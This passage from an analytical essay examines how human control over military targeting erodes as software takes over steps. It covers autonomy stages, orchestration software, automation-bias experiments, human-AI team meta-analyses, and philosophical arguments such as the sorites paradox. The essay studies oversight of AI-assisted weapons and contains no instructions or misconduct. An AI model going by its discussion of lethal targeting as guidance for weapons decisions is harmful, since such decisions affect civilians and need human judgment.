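The officer who decides hourly has ten times as much control as the other if control is measured by the number of approvals, but the same amount if it is measured by minutes of study. The hourly officer has much more control if the measure is how current the information is, since each judgement is a few minutes old when the missile is launched, while the other officer's is nine hours old by the last attack. The hourly officer can also learn during the night. If film of the 11 p.m. attack shows irrigation pipes in the wreckage, the officer can reject the next lorry that looks the same.

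But suppose that three of the targets are the only bridges into the town. The officer with the plan sees all three on one map and may notice that destroying them would cut the town off from its hospital. The hourly officer approves the attack on one bridge at 10 p.m. and another at 1 a.m., and a replacement approves the third at 5. Each attack may have a good reason, but nobody has decided to isolate the town. The additional approvals gave these officers more control over each attack but less over the combined result of all ten.

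The comparison also depends on how officers use any time they save. An officer who could review the whole plan in ten minutes might spend the other twenty looking for mistakes. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a less hopeful pattern, which the researchers David Woods and Erik Hollnagel called the law of stretched systems: people use any improvement to work at a new intensity and tempo. If that happened here, the officer would get two more plans to approve in the twenty minutes saved.

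### When the software moves and the weapon does not

The stage of a weapon can also stay the same while control over its targets changes. In a hypothetical brigade with six missile launchers, software matches targets to launchers, a staff officer at headquarters approves each match, and the launcher's operator then approves the shot. Assigning targets and firing are both at stage 2. After an update, the software sends each match to a launcher automatically unless the staff officer cancels it within twenty seconds. Assigning targets is now at stage 3, but firing is still at stage 2, and the operators have the same screen, button and manual as before.

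If everyone does nothing, there is still no missile launch, so the silence test shows no change for the attack as a whole. But an attack used to need the active consent of two people and now needs that of only one. The staff officer, whose approval is no longer needed, could see all six launchers, the other targets and the friendly units nearby. The operator sees only one target and its coordinates. The software has also gained influence over which targets the brigade does not attack, because a launcher busy with one target cannot attack another.

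In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue that the rules should cover software that commands weapons. They distinguish autonomy on the platform, such as a drone that navigates and finds targets by itself, from a layer of "orchestration" above it. Orchestration software combines sensor feeds, keeps aircraft out of each other's way and assigns tasks to hundreds or thousands of machines. Ukraine and Russia already use this kind of software, though people still make many of the decisions. Bondar and Mande argue that the Pentagon's definition has always depended on the human's role in targeting, not on what the weapon is made of, but that people read it as covering only drones and munitions. They would apply it to any agent that can select and engage targets without further intervention, including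 command software.

Scharre and Horowitz had already written in 2015 that a weapon system includes the launching platform, sensors, communications links and targeting process as well as the munition. One targeting process may now direct more weapons. An error in the brigade's assignment software can misdirect all six launchers, while one in a missile's own software misdirects only that missile.

Even so, the new definition would not clearly cover the brigade's update. The assignment software selects targets but cannot engage one until an operator approves the shot. It would meet the definition only if the launchers also moved to stage 3, and by then the staff officer's approval would have been removed long before. Bondar and Mande also say that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to death or destruction. That would include the assignment software, but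 perhaps also a program that decides which launcher gets ammunition first. The CSIS proposal identifies a real gap in how people read the rules, but does not settle how far back along the decision chain a weapon begins.

### Control by design and by command

If control can move from a launcher to the software above it, it can also move from the moment of firing to much earlier decisions, and several writers argue that it belongs there. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) count design, testing and training as one of three essential components of human control. The other two are that operators make informed, conscious decisions to use the weapon and that they have enough information to ensure its use is lawful.

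Michael Santoro, a professor of management, gives design a much larger role. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, he imagines a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so soldiers look at how a van moves, when it appears and whether its behavior is unusual for the area. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. If they are not, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for a decision to kill.

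More broadly, Santoro argues that somebody must choose between missing more real threats and flagging more harmless vehicles. Suppose that a thousand white vans cross the district in a month and ten carry explosives. At a sensitive setting, the software flags nine of the ten, along with fifty harmless vans. At a stricter setting, it flags six, along with five harmless ones. Whoever picks the stricter setting lets three more bombs through and spares forty-five more harmless vans from being treated as threats. That choice applies to all thousand vans and is made before any of them appears. Santoro thinks it should follow from military doctrine and the rules of engagement, and should not vary with how tired a soldier is. He would keep operators, but have them watch for signs that the whole system is failing instead of second-guessing each target.

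Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), they argue that final approval comes too late, because by then software may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person a narrow choice. They would instead build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights, an idea they express in the mathematics of signals. A system's possible behaviour, A(f), has slow components, such as the aim of the operation, and fast ones, such as a swerve to avoid fire. A weighting function, W(f), preserves the slow components and strengthens or weakens the fast ones according to the circumstances, much as an audio engineer adjusts the treble. The result is the actual behaviour, S(f). The harder problem is to turn an order such as "protect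 the town" into weights, and the article reports no trial of the idea.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as one from control to command. Its model is mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a leader states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. An officer who commands a platoon this way does not approve each soldier's every move, but few people would say the officer has lost control. Hepworth and colleagues think the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes fairly simple machines and close management of each one. But mission command relies on subordinates who understand why the order matters and who earn trust over time. For several of its principles, Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet them.

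All these proposals rely on people being able to decide in advance what should happen in situations they have not seen. Suppose the strike cell's engineers forbid attacks within 200 metres of a bus, because buses carry civilians. Then the region runs short of diesel, the buses stop, and families flee on farm trailers. The software follows its rule and attacks a lorry next to a trailer full of children. The Defense Science Board found that troops in recent wars had often used unmanned systems in ways the engineers had not anticipated. It also found that the military, in its rush to deploy those systems, had skipped much of the formal testing that control by design depends on.

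Santoro anticipates this objection and replies that it applies to people too. He sees no reason why one exhausted operator would better handle a situation that is too new for a model trained on a great deal of data. He has a point when the operator has only seconds to decide and no information that the software lacks. But the operator does not have to classify the trailer correctly. It may be enough to notice that something is odd and hold fire, which the software will not do unless someone has trained it to recognise that kind of oddness. A bad rule also applies at every launcher that runs the software until engineers correct it, whereas a tired operator makes one bad decision at a time. The disagreement depends largely on whether an operator who has become a monitor will still notice the trailer.

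Moving control to the design stage also changes who has it. It passes from an officer at the front to engineers, purchasing officials and generals, some of whom work for a private company. Bondar and Mande want the US military to own its orchestration software partly so that a chief executive cannot make decisions this important. Measuring only how much control humans have would not show this change.

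### Comparing steps without a common unit

These objections weaken the simplest version of the argument that small steps add up. The loss of control from a ranked list cannot be added to the loss from a countdown, because the list affects how the officer sees the choice, while the countdown affects whether the operator can stop the result.

Even if human control had a unit, adding up separate losses of control could give the wrong total. Suppose the analyst and the operator each independently catch 80 per cent of wrongly chosen targets, and what matters is the share they miss. Together they miss 4 per cent. Removing either check raises this to 20 per cent, an increase of 16 points. Removing both lets every wrong target through, an increase of 96 points, but two reviewers who each assessed one removal against the original arrangement would predict a combined increase of 32.

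People can still recognise a cumulative shift by comparing the start with the end on each dimension separately. In the strike cell's original arrangement, people steered the drone, judged the video, chose the lorry and fired. If software now does all four, and the operator has twenty seconds to cancel, human control has decreased on every function, and seeing this doesn't require a common unit of measurement. The result is less clear if software took over the search but the officer gained ten minutes to examine each target. Whether control decreased overall then depends on how much each dimension matters, which reasonable people may judge differently.

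The same comparison helps to assess the claim that control has merely moved. If the cell stops requiring the officer's approval but somebody has tightened the limits on area and time, tested the software on farm traffic, or let the officer set the software's rules, the cell has exchanged one kind of control for another. Its commanders can then argue about whether the exchange was worth it. If nobody has done any of these things, the officer has lost control that no one else has gained.

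## Control on paper and control in practice

An officer can also lose control while the rules, the software's settings and job titles stay the same. Nominal control is the role that rules or system design assign to a person. Effective control is a person's ability to understand, judge and change what the system does before it takes effect. The four stages mostly describe nominal control, since a manual can specify who selects the target and what happens if nobody responds. The exception is the boundary between stages 3 and 4, which depends on whether anyone could in practice stop the attack in time.

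A person can have more or less control in practice than on paper. An operator who is allowed to reject any attack but sees no video has less control in practice. If the officer always follows an analyst's labels, the analyst may in effect choose the cell's targets without any formal say over them.

### What effective control requires

To have effective control, an operator needs information independent of the machine's, enough time, competence, the authority to refuse and a workable alternative. Suppose the strike cell is at stage 2 and its software has selected the covered lorry. At first the operator can watch the drone's raw video, has five minutes to decide and has spent years learning to recognise launchers. The operator may also refuse without asking anyone, and can send a second drone to follow the lorry while the analysts take another look. If any one of these is taken away, the operator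 may still press the button but have little control over the decision.

Headquarters might replace the raw video with a map to save bandwidth. The operator then sees a red box around a symbol and the figure 94 per cent, both produced by the software that selected the lorry. The operator can still refuse, but has nothing to base a refusal on. More screens would not help if the same software fed them, because a radar symbol that the software had matched to the lorry would agree with the red box even when both were wrong.

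Now suppose the video is back, but the software sends forty proposals an hour. A proper check takes three minutes, so the operator can check at most twenty. Nobody has set a deadline, but the lorries would drive off if the operator took too long. A guaranteed minimum review time, such as the five seconds in one proposed rule, helps only if a person can finish the check in that time.

If the pace drops again but the experienced operator has left, the replacement may have learned the job on the new software and never had to tell a rocket tube from an irrigation pipe without a label on the screen. Keeping the experienced operator might only delay the problem, because people forget skills they no longer use. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists loss of manual skill among the consequences of taking people out of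 direct control, along with slower detection of problems, too much trust in the computer and a weaker grasp of what the system is doing.

An operator can lose the authority to refuse even if no order forbids refusing. The commander might ask for a written explanation of every refusal but not of any approval, and use each morning's briefing to review the launchers that escaped. The operator is still allowed to refuse, but now has a reason to approve doubtful targets. People can also be unsure whether a decision is theirs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's skill at using AI, argues that they must be able to tell which decisions are theirs to make, however confidently the AI offers to make them.

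Finally, another unit might borrow the second drone, which lets an operator who doubts the label check it in ten minutes. Without that drone, the operator has to choose between attacking what may be a farm lorry and risking that a launcher goes on shelling the town. Waiting may lead to deaths in the town, so many people would approve the attack, even with good video, plenty of time and full authority.

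The cell stays at stage 2 in all of these versions, and an inspector running the silence test would find no difference between them. A stage 3 cell with raw video and a ten-minute countdown could give its operator more effective control than any of them.

The share of proposals that an operator approves is a poor measure of effective control. Someone who approves 98 out of 100 may be approving without looking, or the software may have been right 98 times. A trainer could find out by hiding known mistakes among the proposals and counting how often the operator rejects them, and how often the operator rejects correct proposals. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calls for measuring both. Suppose 20 of 200 proposed targets are wrong. An operator who rejects all 200 catches every mistake but shows no judgement. One who rejects 16 of the wrong targets and 9 of the 180 right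 ones is checking the software and mostly getting it right.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the demand that people's control over weapons be real as well as formal. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines it to mean that people are able to make all the moral decisions and machines make none. The paper counts a decision as moral if it affects human values such as life, privacy or freedom. People can make such decisions only if they have enough time and information and understand the situation. Someone whom a system leaves to decide without these becomes a scapegoat for the faults of the design. Writers on automation call this a "moral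 crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Another definition of human control has two tests, called tracking and tracing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a system passes the tracking test if its behaviour responds to people's reasons. It fails the tracing test if the manager named as responsible neither understands the system nor can change it. The strike cell attacks launchers to stop the shelling of the town. If a ceasefire begins at noon and a drone beyond radio range attacks a launcher at one o'clock, the drone fails the tracking test. The cell fails the tracing test if its officer has to answer for software that nobody has explained to anyone in the command post. Neither test depends on whether someone pressed a button, so a stage 2 cell can fail both.

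States can agree on the phrase and still disagree about what it demands, partly because people can exercise control at different times. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, exercised before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, exercised as it arises. Prior control gives people more time to think, but they must rely on older information than they would have in real time. Few people would say that a guided torpedo makes a moral decision when it hits the ship its crew chose. The answer is less clear for a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain ship's sound, and even less clear for an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues think no clear line separates carrying out a decision from making one, and they leave the distinction to expert judgement.

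A government that wants a ban on autonomous weapons can take "meaningful control" to mean that a person must judge each target at the time of the attack, while one that relies on missile defences can reply that the officer who set the system's limits and switched it on has already exercised such control. The US directive on autonomy in weapons does not use the term. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying when anyone has to exercise that judgement.

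Military interests widen the disagreement. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, armed forces want machines that can act alone because enemies jam radio links, some attacks come too fast for remote control, and large swarms would need too many operators. A rule that required live approval would hamper them most in those situations. They also warn that a badly defined ban could impose irresponsible limits on the states that accept it. Van Diggelen and colleagues work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and designed their methods with military users, so they have reason to prefer good design to prohibition. But their definition is demanding, and it also covers software that labels contacts as friendly or hostile for somebody else to act on.

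This dispute is about facts as well as values, because requiring a person's approval protects people from a machine's mistakes only if the person approving tends to notice them.

### How people handle wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. An operator who approves an attack on the irrigation pipes because the software labelled them as rocket tubes commits an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when the software fails to flag a launcher and nobody looks for it. Kaber and Endsley give an example of an error of omission from a 1987 crash at Detroit that killed all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the wings properly for take-off and relied on an automatic warning, which failed to sound.

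Mammogram readings provide the clearest numbers for errors of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so experience gave only partial protection. However, the experimenters had made up the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases would probably lose its users' trust.

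In an experiment for the US Navy, 64 engineering students had to redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to a new target, using a printed table of missiles, targets and the time left to decide. Each did the task once with symbols marking the computer's three best choices and once without. For half of them, the briefing included intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong. Students decided faster with the symbols, but not significantly more accurately. With the symbols, they made significantly more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024, so chance alone would produce such a difference about once in forty tries), although the briefing contained everything they needed to reject the wrong recommendation. The designers left recommendations out of their next prototype.

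Bad advice can leave people worse off than no advice. In an experiment with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, those with a computer aid did better than those without one when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports a similar result from a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide accurately, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without help. The article adds that people defer more as the advice gets harder to check. Time pressure may matter too. In another study of Tomahawk planning, people used the automation significantly more often when they were short of time, although how they solved the problem did not change significantly.

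Most of this evidence predates language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident text could make automation bias worse, but its literature search found no direct test of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer AI and appears to vary in size with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

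*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which the AI model had little confidence in its own answer, where a person's judgement should matter most. The model got 46 of these right and 76 wrong. People who saw its top answers adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. This tendency to follow wrong suggestions is a problem for any arrangement in which the machine handles the easy cases and passes the hard ones to a person along with its best guess.

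### Experience with AI and reliance on it

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. Patriot crews and their computers failed at a similar task in 2003, when they shot down friendly aircraft. After five practice rounds, each respondent identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst that had either finished "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

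The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They measured AI background with an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. People at the bottom of the index switched answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with moderate backgrounds and fell to 16 per cent at the top. The fall to 16 per cent describes an unusual group, because three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 and nobody scored above 0.86. Respondents who got every practice question right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

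Respondents switched their answers in 23 per cent of all rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers and the advice was random, so it contradicted the respondent about half the time. If nobody abandoned an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, respondents switched in nearly half of the rounds in which the adviser disagreed.

A switch could follow good or bad advice, so the rates measure reliance, not error. Horowitz and Kahn also found that, among respondents who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to help people judge when to follow its advice. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can fairly represent the junior personnel who would identify aircraft. That is plausible for the visual task, but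 the respondents had little military training, no commander and nothing to lose if they were wrong.

### When people stop choosing

All these experiments test whether people catch a wrong suggestion, but people may also have to take over when the automation stops working. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific after its autopilot failed. The autopilot had been compensating for a failing engine, so the pilot did not know about the engine problem until then. The jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

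In 1995 researchers reproduced a milder version of this problem in a navigation task where people used an expert system, a program that gives advice based on written rules. How much control people had kept before the system failed strongly affected how well they understood the situation, and those who understood it less well took longer to decide after the failure. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. A common explanation is that people who only watch take in information passively, without having to work out what it means as they would if they had to act.

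A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, examined how people's performance changes as automation increases. It used a rank correlation, where +1 means that performance improved with every increase in automation, −1 means that it worsened with every increase, and 0 means no consistent pattern. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance, while the automation worked, and −0.34 for performance after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. More automation also went with a poorer grasp of the situation (−0.29), although the results were inconsistent across experiments.

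The loss was concentrated at the point where automation goes from helping people gather and analyse information to also helping them select an action. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery from a breakdown. The second figure is fragile because only two of the six measured recovery, but a plausible reason for it is that people remember and understand a choice better if they have made it themselves.

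In the strike cell, this point lies between software that labels the three lorries and software that recommends which one to attack. A ranked list may already be past it, although the cell is still at stage 1. People might therefore lose much of their ability to recover from a failure before the cell reaches stage 2, and well before the silence test shows any change. In the laboratory, the automation stopped, so people knew they had to take over. Recovery may be harder in the strike cell, because a wrongly chosen lorry looks the same on the screen as a correctly chosen one.

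Kaber and Endsley's experiment also suggests that choosing an action matters more than carrying it out. Thirty students had to clear boxes from a screen before they reached its centre, with one of ten levels of help from the computer. The students cleared far more boxes when the computer carried out actions they had chosen than when they did everything by hand. They cleared fewer when the computer also helped plan the strategy than when they planned alone. They let the most boxes reach the centre when they worked entirely by hand.

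Jamieson and Skraaning consider the meta-analysis's choice of experiments reasonable, but doubt that laboratory data can predict performance in any fairly complex system. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. The results are better evidence of which design changes are dangerous than of how often a trained crew would fail.

### When the machine is the better judge

People also reject good advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found that under-reliance on AI was more common than over-reliance, although context made a substantial difference. It also cites evidence from Kleinberg and colleagues that judges systematically ignore helpful AI recommendations about bail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool but later returned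 to their earlier habits.

Doctors can fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with the model had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the model spent almost nine minutes on each case, so haste doesn't explain the result.

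Unaided human judgement is not a reliable standard in combat either. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, who developed a decision aid for US Navy officers, first tested experienced officers on the existing equipment in intense simulated coastal scenarios. The officers periodically lost track of the situation. Morrison and colleagues attributed this partly to systems that served the officers badly, which is an argument for better machines. No AI was involved when Ramos authorised fire on his own men in 2009.

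*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

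One experiment in the analysis shows both patterns with the same design. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When it was classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI over themselves.

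A human check can still work when the machine is better on average. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing court cases in which the defendant never responded. People working alone did worse than the assistant on every legal requirement they had to check. With its help, they closed the gap and did better than the assistant alone on most requirements. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them. Reviewers in this kind of legal work have time and written evidence, two of the things a crew under fire is most likely to lack.

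These results show that a person's approval does not always make a decision safer. But approval may still be worth keeping when it lowers accuracy, because accuracy treats all mistakes as equal. Suppose the cell's software proposes attacks on 100 lorries, of which 95 are launchers and 5 are farm lorries. The operator refuses 3 of the farm lorries and, by mistake, 6 of the launchers. These refusals reduce the number of correct decisions from 95 to 92, but they also reduce the number of farm lorries attacked from five to two. Whether sparing three farm lorries is worth letting six launchers escape depends on what the launchers would have hit, which accuracy does not measure.

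The experiments also use tasks with known answers, such as whether a review is fake. No such answer exists for whether an attack would cause too much civilian harm for its military value, so the officer and the software cannot be compared in the same way. Average results are also a poor guide to rare conditions, in which software that usually outperforms people may do much worse than they do. A human check is therefore most justified when the person knows something the software does not, and least justified when both have the same data and the software interprets it better.

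### Which remedies work

Designers have most often tried to help people by explaining the AI's advice or showing how confident it is. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Explanations can also do harm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the team more accurate than showing only the answer and the AI's confidence in it. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In the strike cell, a sentence about why the lorry resembles a launcher would probably persuade the operator more than it helped. A link to the two seconds of video in which the canvas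 lifts would let the operator check.

Changing the order of the work has better support. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people over-rely less if they have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Deciding first is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a related method, in which people answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. These participants did not show the same pattern of doing well only where the model was right. But deciding first does not always work, since all of Horowitz and Kahn's respondents gave an answer before they received advice, and many then dropped it.

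A stronger measure is to withhold the recommendation. After the icing experiment, the researchers advised designers to show pilots the state of the aircraft but not tell them what to do unless the advice was perfectly reliable. Similarly, the Tomahawk designers kept the computer's search for usable missiles but left the choice among them to the operator. Withholding the recommendation avoids the point where the meta-analysis found the sharpest loss, but it gives up the speed of recommendations, and also their accuracy when they are better than the person's own judgment.

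Training and experience help, but not enough to rely on. When the suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5 per cent of the images correctly. That was about 26 percentage points more than inexperienced radiologists, but little more than half their own score when the suggestions were right. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may gain more from language models if they also receive training in AI. Such training would help them use good advice, but might not help them catch bad advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand their systems. But it also concludes, from a comparison of Airbus and Boeing cockpits, that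 interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

A forced delay would restore only one of the five conditions. It could help an operator who needs another minute to study raw video, but not one who sees only a red box and has nothing more to examine. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial had up to an hour for six cases and still made little use of a model that outperformed them.

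Dividing the task may work better than having a person check the machine's complete answer. The designers of only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled decided beforehand which parts people and AI would each do. In those three, the teams did better on average than either people or AI alone (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the result was far from significant. The strike cell could try a version of this in which the software finds the lorries and plots their routes, and the officer marks a target on the raw video before seeing the software's choice. If the two choices differed, the analysts would look again. This would add a minute or two to each attack, and the cell would have time for that if the target were a parked lorry, but a ship's crew would not if a missile were seconds away.

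## The argument that small steps add up

During a week of heavy shelling, an officer could reasonably stop marking targets on the raw video before seeing the software's choice, and half a year later a successor could reasonably drop another check. The argument that such changes add up has four premises:

1. Each step is small, and people can defend it on its own.
2. The steps compound and do not cancel out.
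3. People judge each step against the one before it, not against the starting point.
4. People seldom reverse a step.

If all four premises are true, control over attacks can shift a long way from people to software without anyone deciding that it should. Whether people reverse steps depends mostly on budgets, training and enemies, so that premise can only be tested against the historical record. The other three are easier to test by reasoning.

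### Who makes the argument

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often use the image of a slope. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes a human role that shrinks gradually as weapons gain new functions. Slijper asked 50 arms companies about their policies. Eleven responded, and eight of those answered the questions. He rated four companies as best practice, 16 as medium concern and 30 as high concern. A company was rated high concern if it worked on relevant technology and gave no meaningful answer, so the figure of 30 partly reflects how many companies do not reply to campaigners. A single survey also cannot show whether the human role is shrinking over time.

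Statements by BAE Systems, a British arms company, come closer to showing a small step. In 2018 it told a German campaign group that there should always be a human in the loop for key decisions such as the use of lethal force. In its later reply to Slijper, it supported "human input over the use of force". Slijper points out that "input" suggests a more distant role than "control". The 2018 wording seems to require stage 2, while "input" could mean only that an officer picks a valley and launches a drone into it. But companies' statements are poor evidence of what their weapons do. According to Slijper, arms makers used "autonomous" as a selling point until the public debate began, and many then started to mention a human in the loop.

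Some organisations openly choose to reduce human control. Slijper quotes ARF, a Russian military research agency, which described combat robots as evolving "with a gradual reduction in the role of the operator". Others can criticise an agency for a decision it has announced. The argument about small steps concerns armed forces that have made no such decision but may end up with just as little human control.

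Annett and Giordano (2026) make a similar argument in *Losing the Loop*, although they want better command rather than a ban. They say people first judge the software's recommendations, then choose among options it has ranked, then only supervise it, and finally influence it mainly through design and authorisation. They think this process removes friction, the delays that used to force people to pause and reflect. They report no measurements, and they overstate the existing safeguard by describing the Pentagon's directive as mandating human involvement in all engagements. The directive requires only "appropriate levels" of human judgement.

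### Whether the steps are small and defensible

One objection is that some steps are large. Replacing the "approve" button with a countdown moves the cell from stage 2 to stage 3, and the silence test would show the change at once. A force that wants to keep control could stop at stage 2.

That would work for the cell as it was first set up. But if the operator no longer sees the raw video and now receives forty proposals an hour, approval has become a formality that delays each attack by a few seconds, and an officer who replaces it with a countdown can truthfully say that little will change. Removing approval looks like the largest step, but it may be one of the smallest in practice if earlier steps have already removed most of the operator's judgement.

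Other steps have no obvious line between them. A ten-minute countdown gives the operator enough time to study the video and cancel a mistaken attack. If 600 seconds is enough, 599 must be as well, because one second could hardly make the difference. If 599 is enough, so is 598. After 600 such steps, the conclusion is that zero seconds is enough.

This is a version of the sorites paradox, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap and which historians usually credit to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. He is supposed to have asked how many grains make a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), such an argument needs a series of values that decide whether a word applies, neighbours in the series that differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first value and false of the last. If E(n) means "n seconds is enough",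 the countdown argument runs:

- E(600) is true.
- For every n from 1 to 600, if E(n) is true, then E(n − 1) is true.
- Therefore E(0) is true.

The same reasoning works in reverse. Zero seconds is not enough, and adding one second never makes it enough, so ten minutes is not enough either. An arms maker could use the first version to defend any countdown, and a campaigner could use the second to condemn every countdown. Most philosophers who study vagueness think the reasoning contains a mistake, but they disagree about what it is. Some think that "enough" has an exact cut-off that nobody can know. Others think that the word has many acceptable precise meanings, each with its own cut-off, so it is true that some second is the cut-off but not true of any particular second that it is. On both views, it is false that a single second never matters.

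A ten-minute countdown and a two-second countdown can therefore differ in important ways even if there is no clear boundary between them. A government could still set a boundary, such as a two-minute minimum, just as it sets a speed limit without believing that one more mile per hour turns safe driving into dangerous driving.

A defender of the changes might object instead that if each of ten decisions was justified, the result must be justified too. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) gives an example in which this seems to fail. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he can stay put or receive $10,000 to move up one setting, but he can never move back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he has good reason to take the money. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is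 in so much pain that he would give back all the money to turn the device off.

His preferences are intransitive, or circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) treats this as one of several ways that choices which each look sensible can together serve a person badly. The strike cell is in a similar position if each change saves a few minutes and removes too little checking for anyone to notice, but its officers would have refused to go from the original arrangement to the final one in a single step.

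Philosophers disagree about where the self-torturer goes wrong. Quinn thought that he should plan a stopping point and keep to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, replies that this cannot explain the mistake of someone who makes no plan, assumes he will stop in time and ends up at 1,000. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that the self-torturer has failed in a vague project, living without too much pain. No single turn of the dial ruined it, just as no single day off prevents an author from finishing a book, but the whole pattern was irrational. White proposes judging the self-torturer's choices by the plans he could reasonably have adopted at the outset, whether or not he adopted one.

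White's answer is useful for the strike cell because nobody there made a plan either. If a reasonable commander would have decided at the start how much checking the cell must always keep, its officers can be at fault for checking less than that, even though nobody wrote it down. The comparison is limited because the self-torturer is one person who gets both the money and the pain. In the strike cell, different officers make the choices over time, and they save minutes while farmers on the valley road bear much of the risk.

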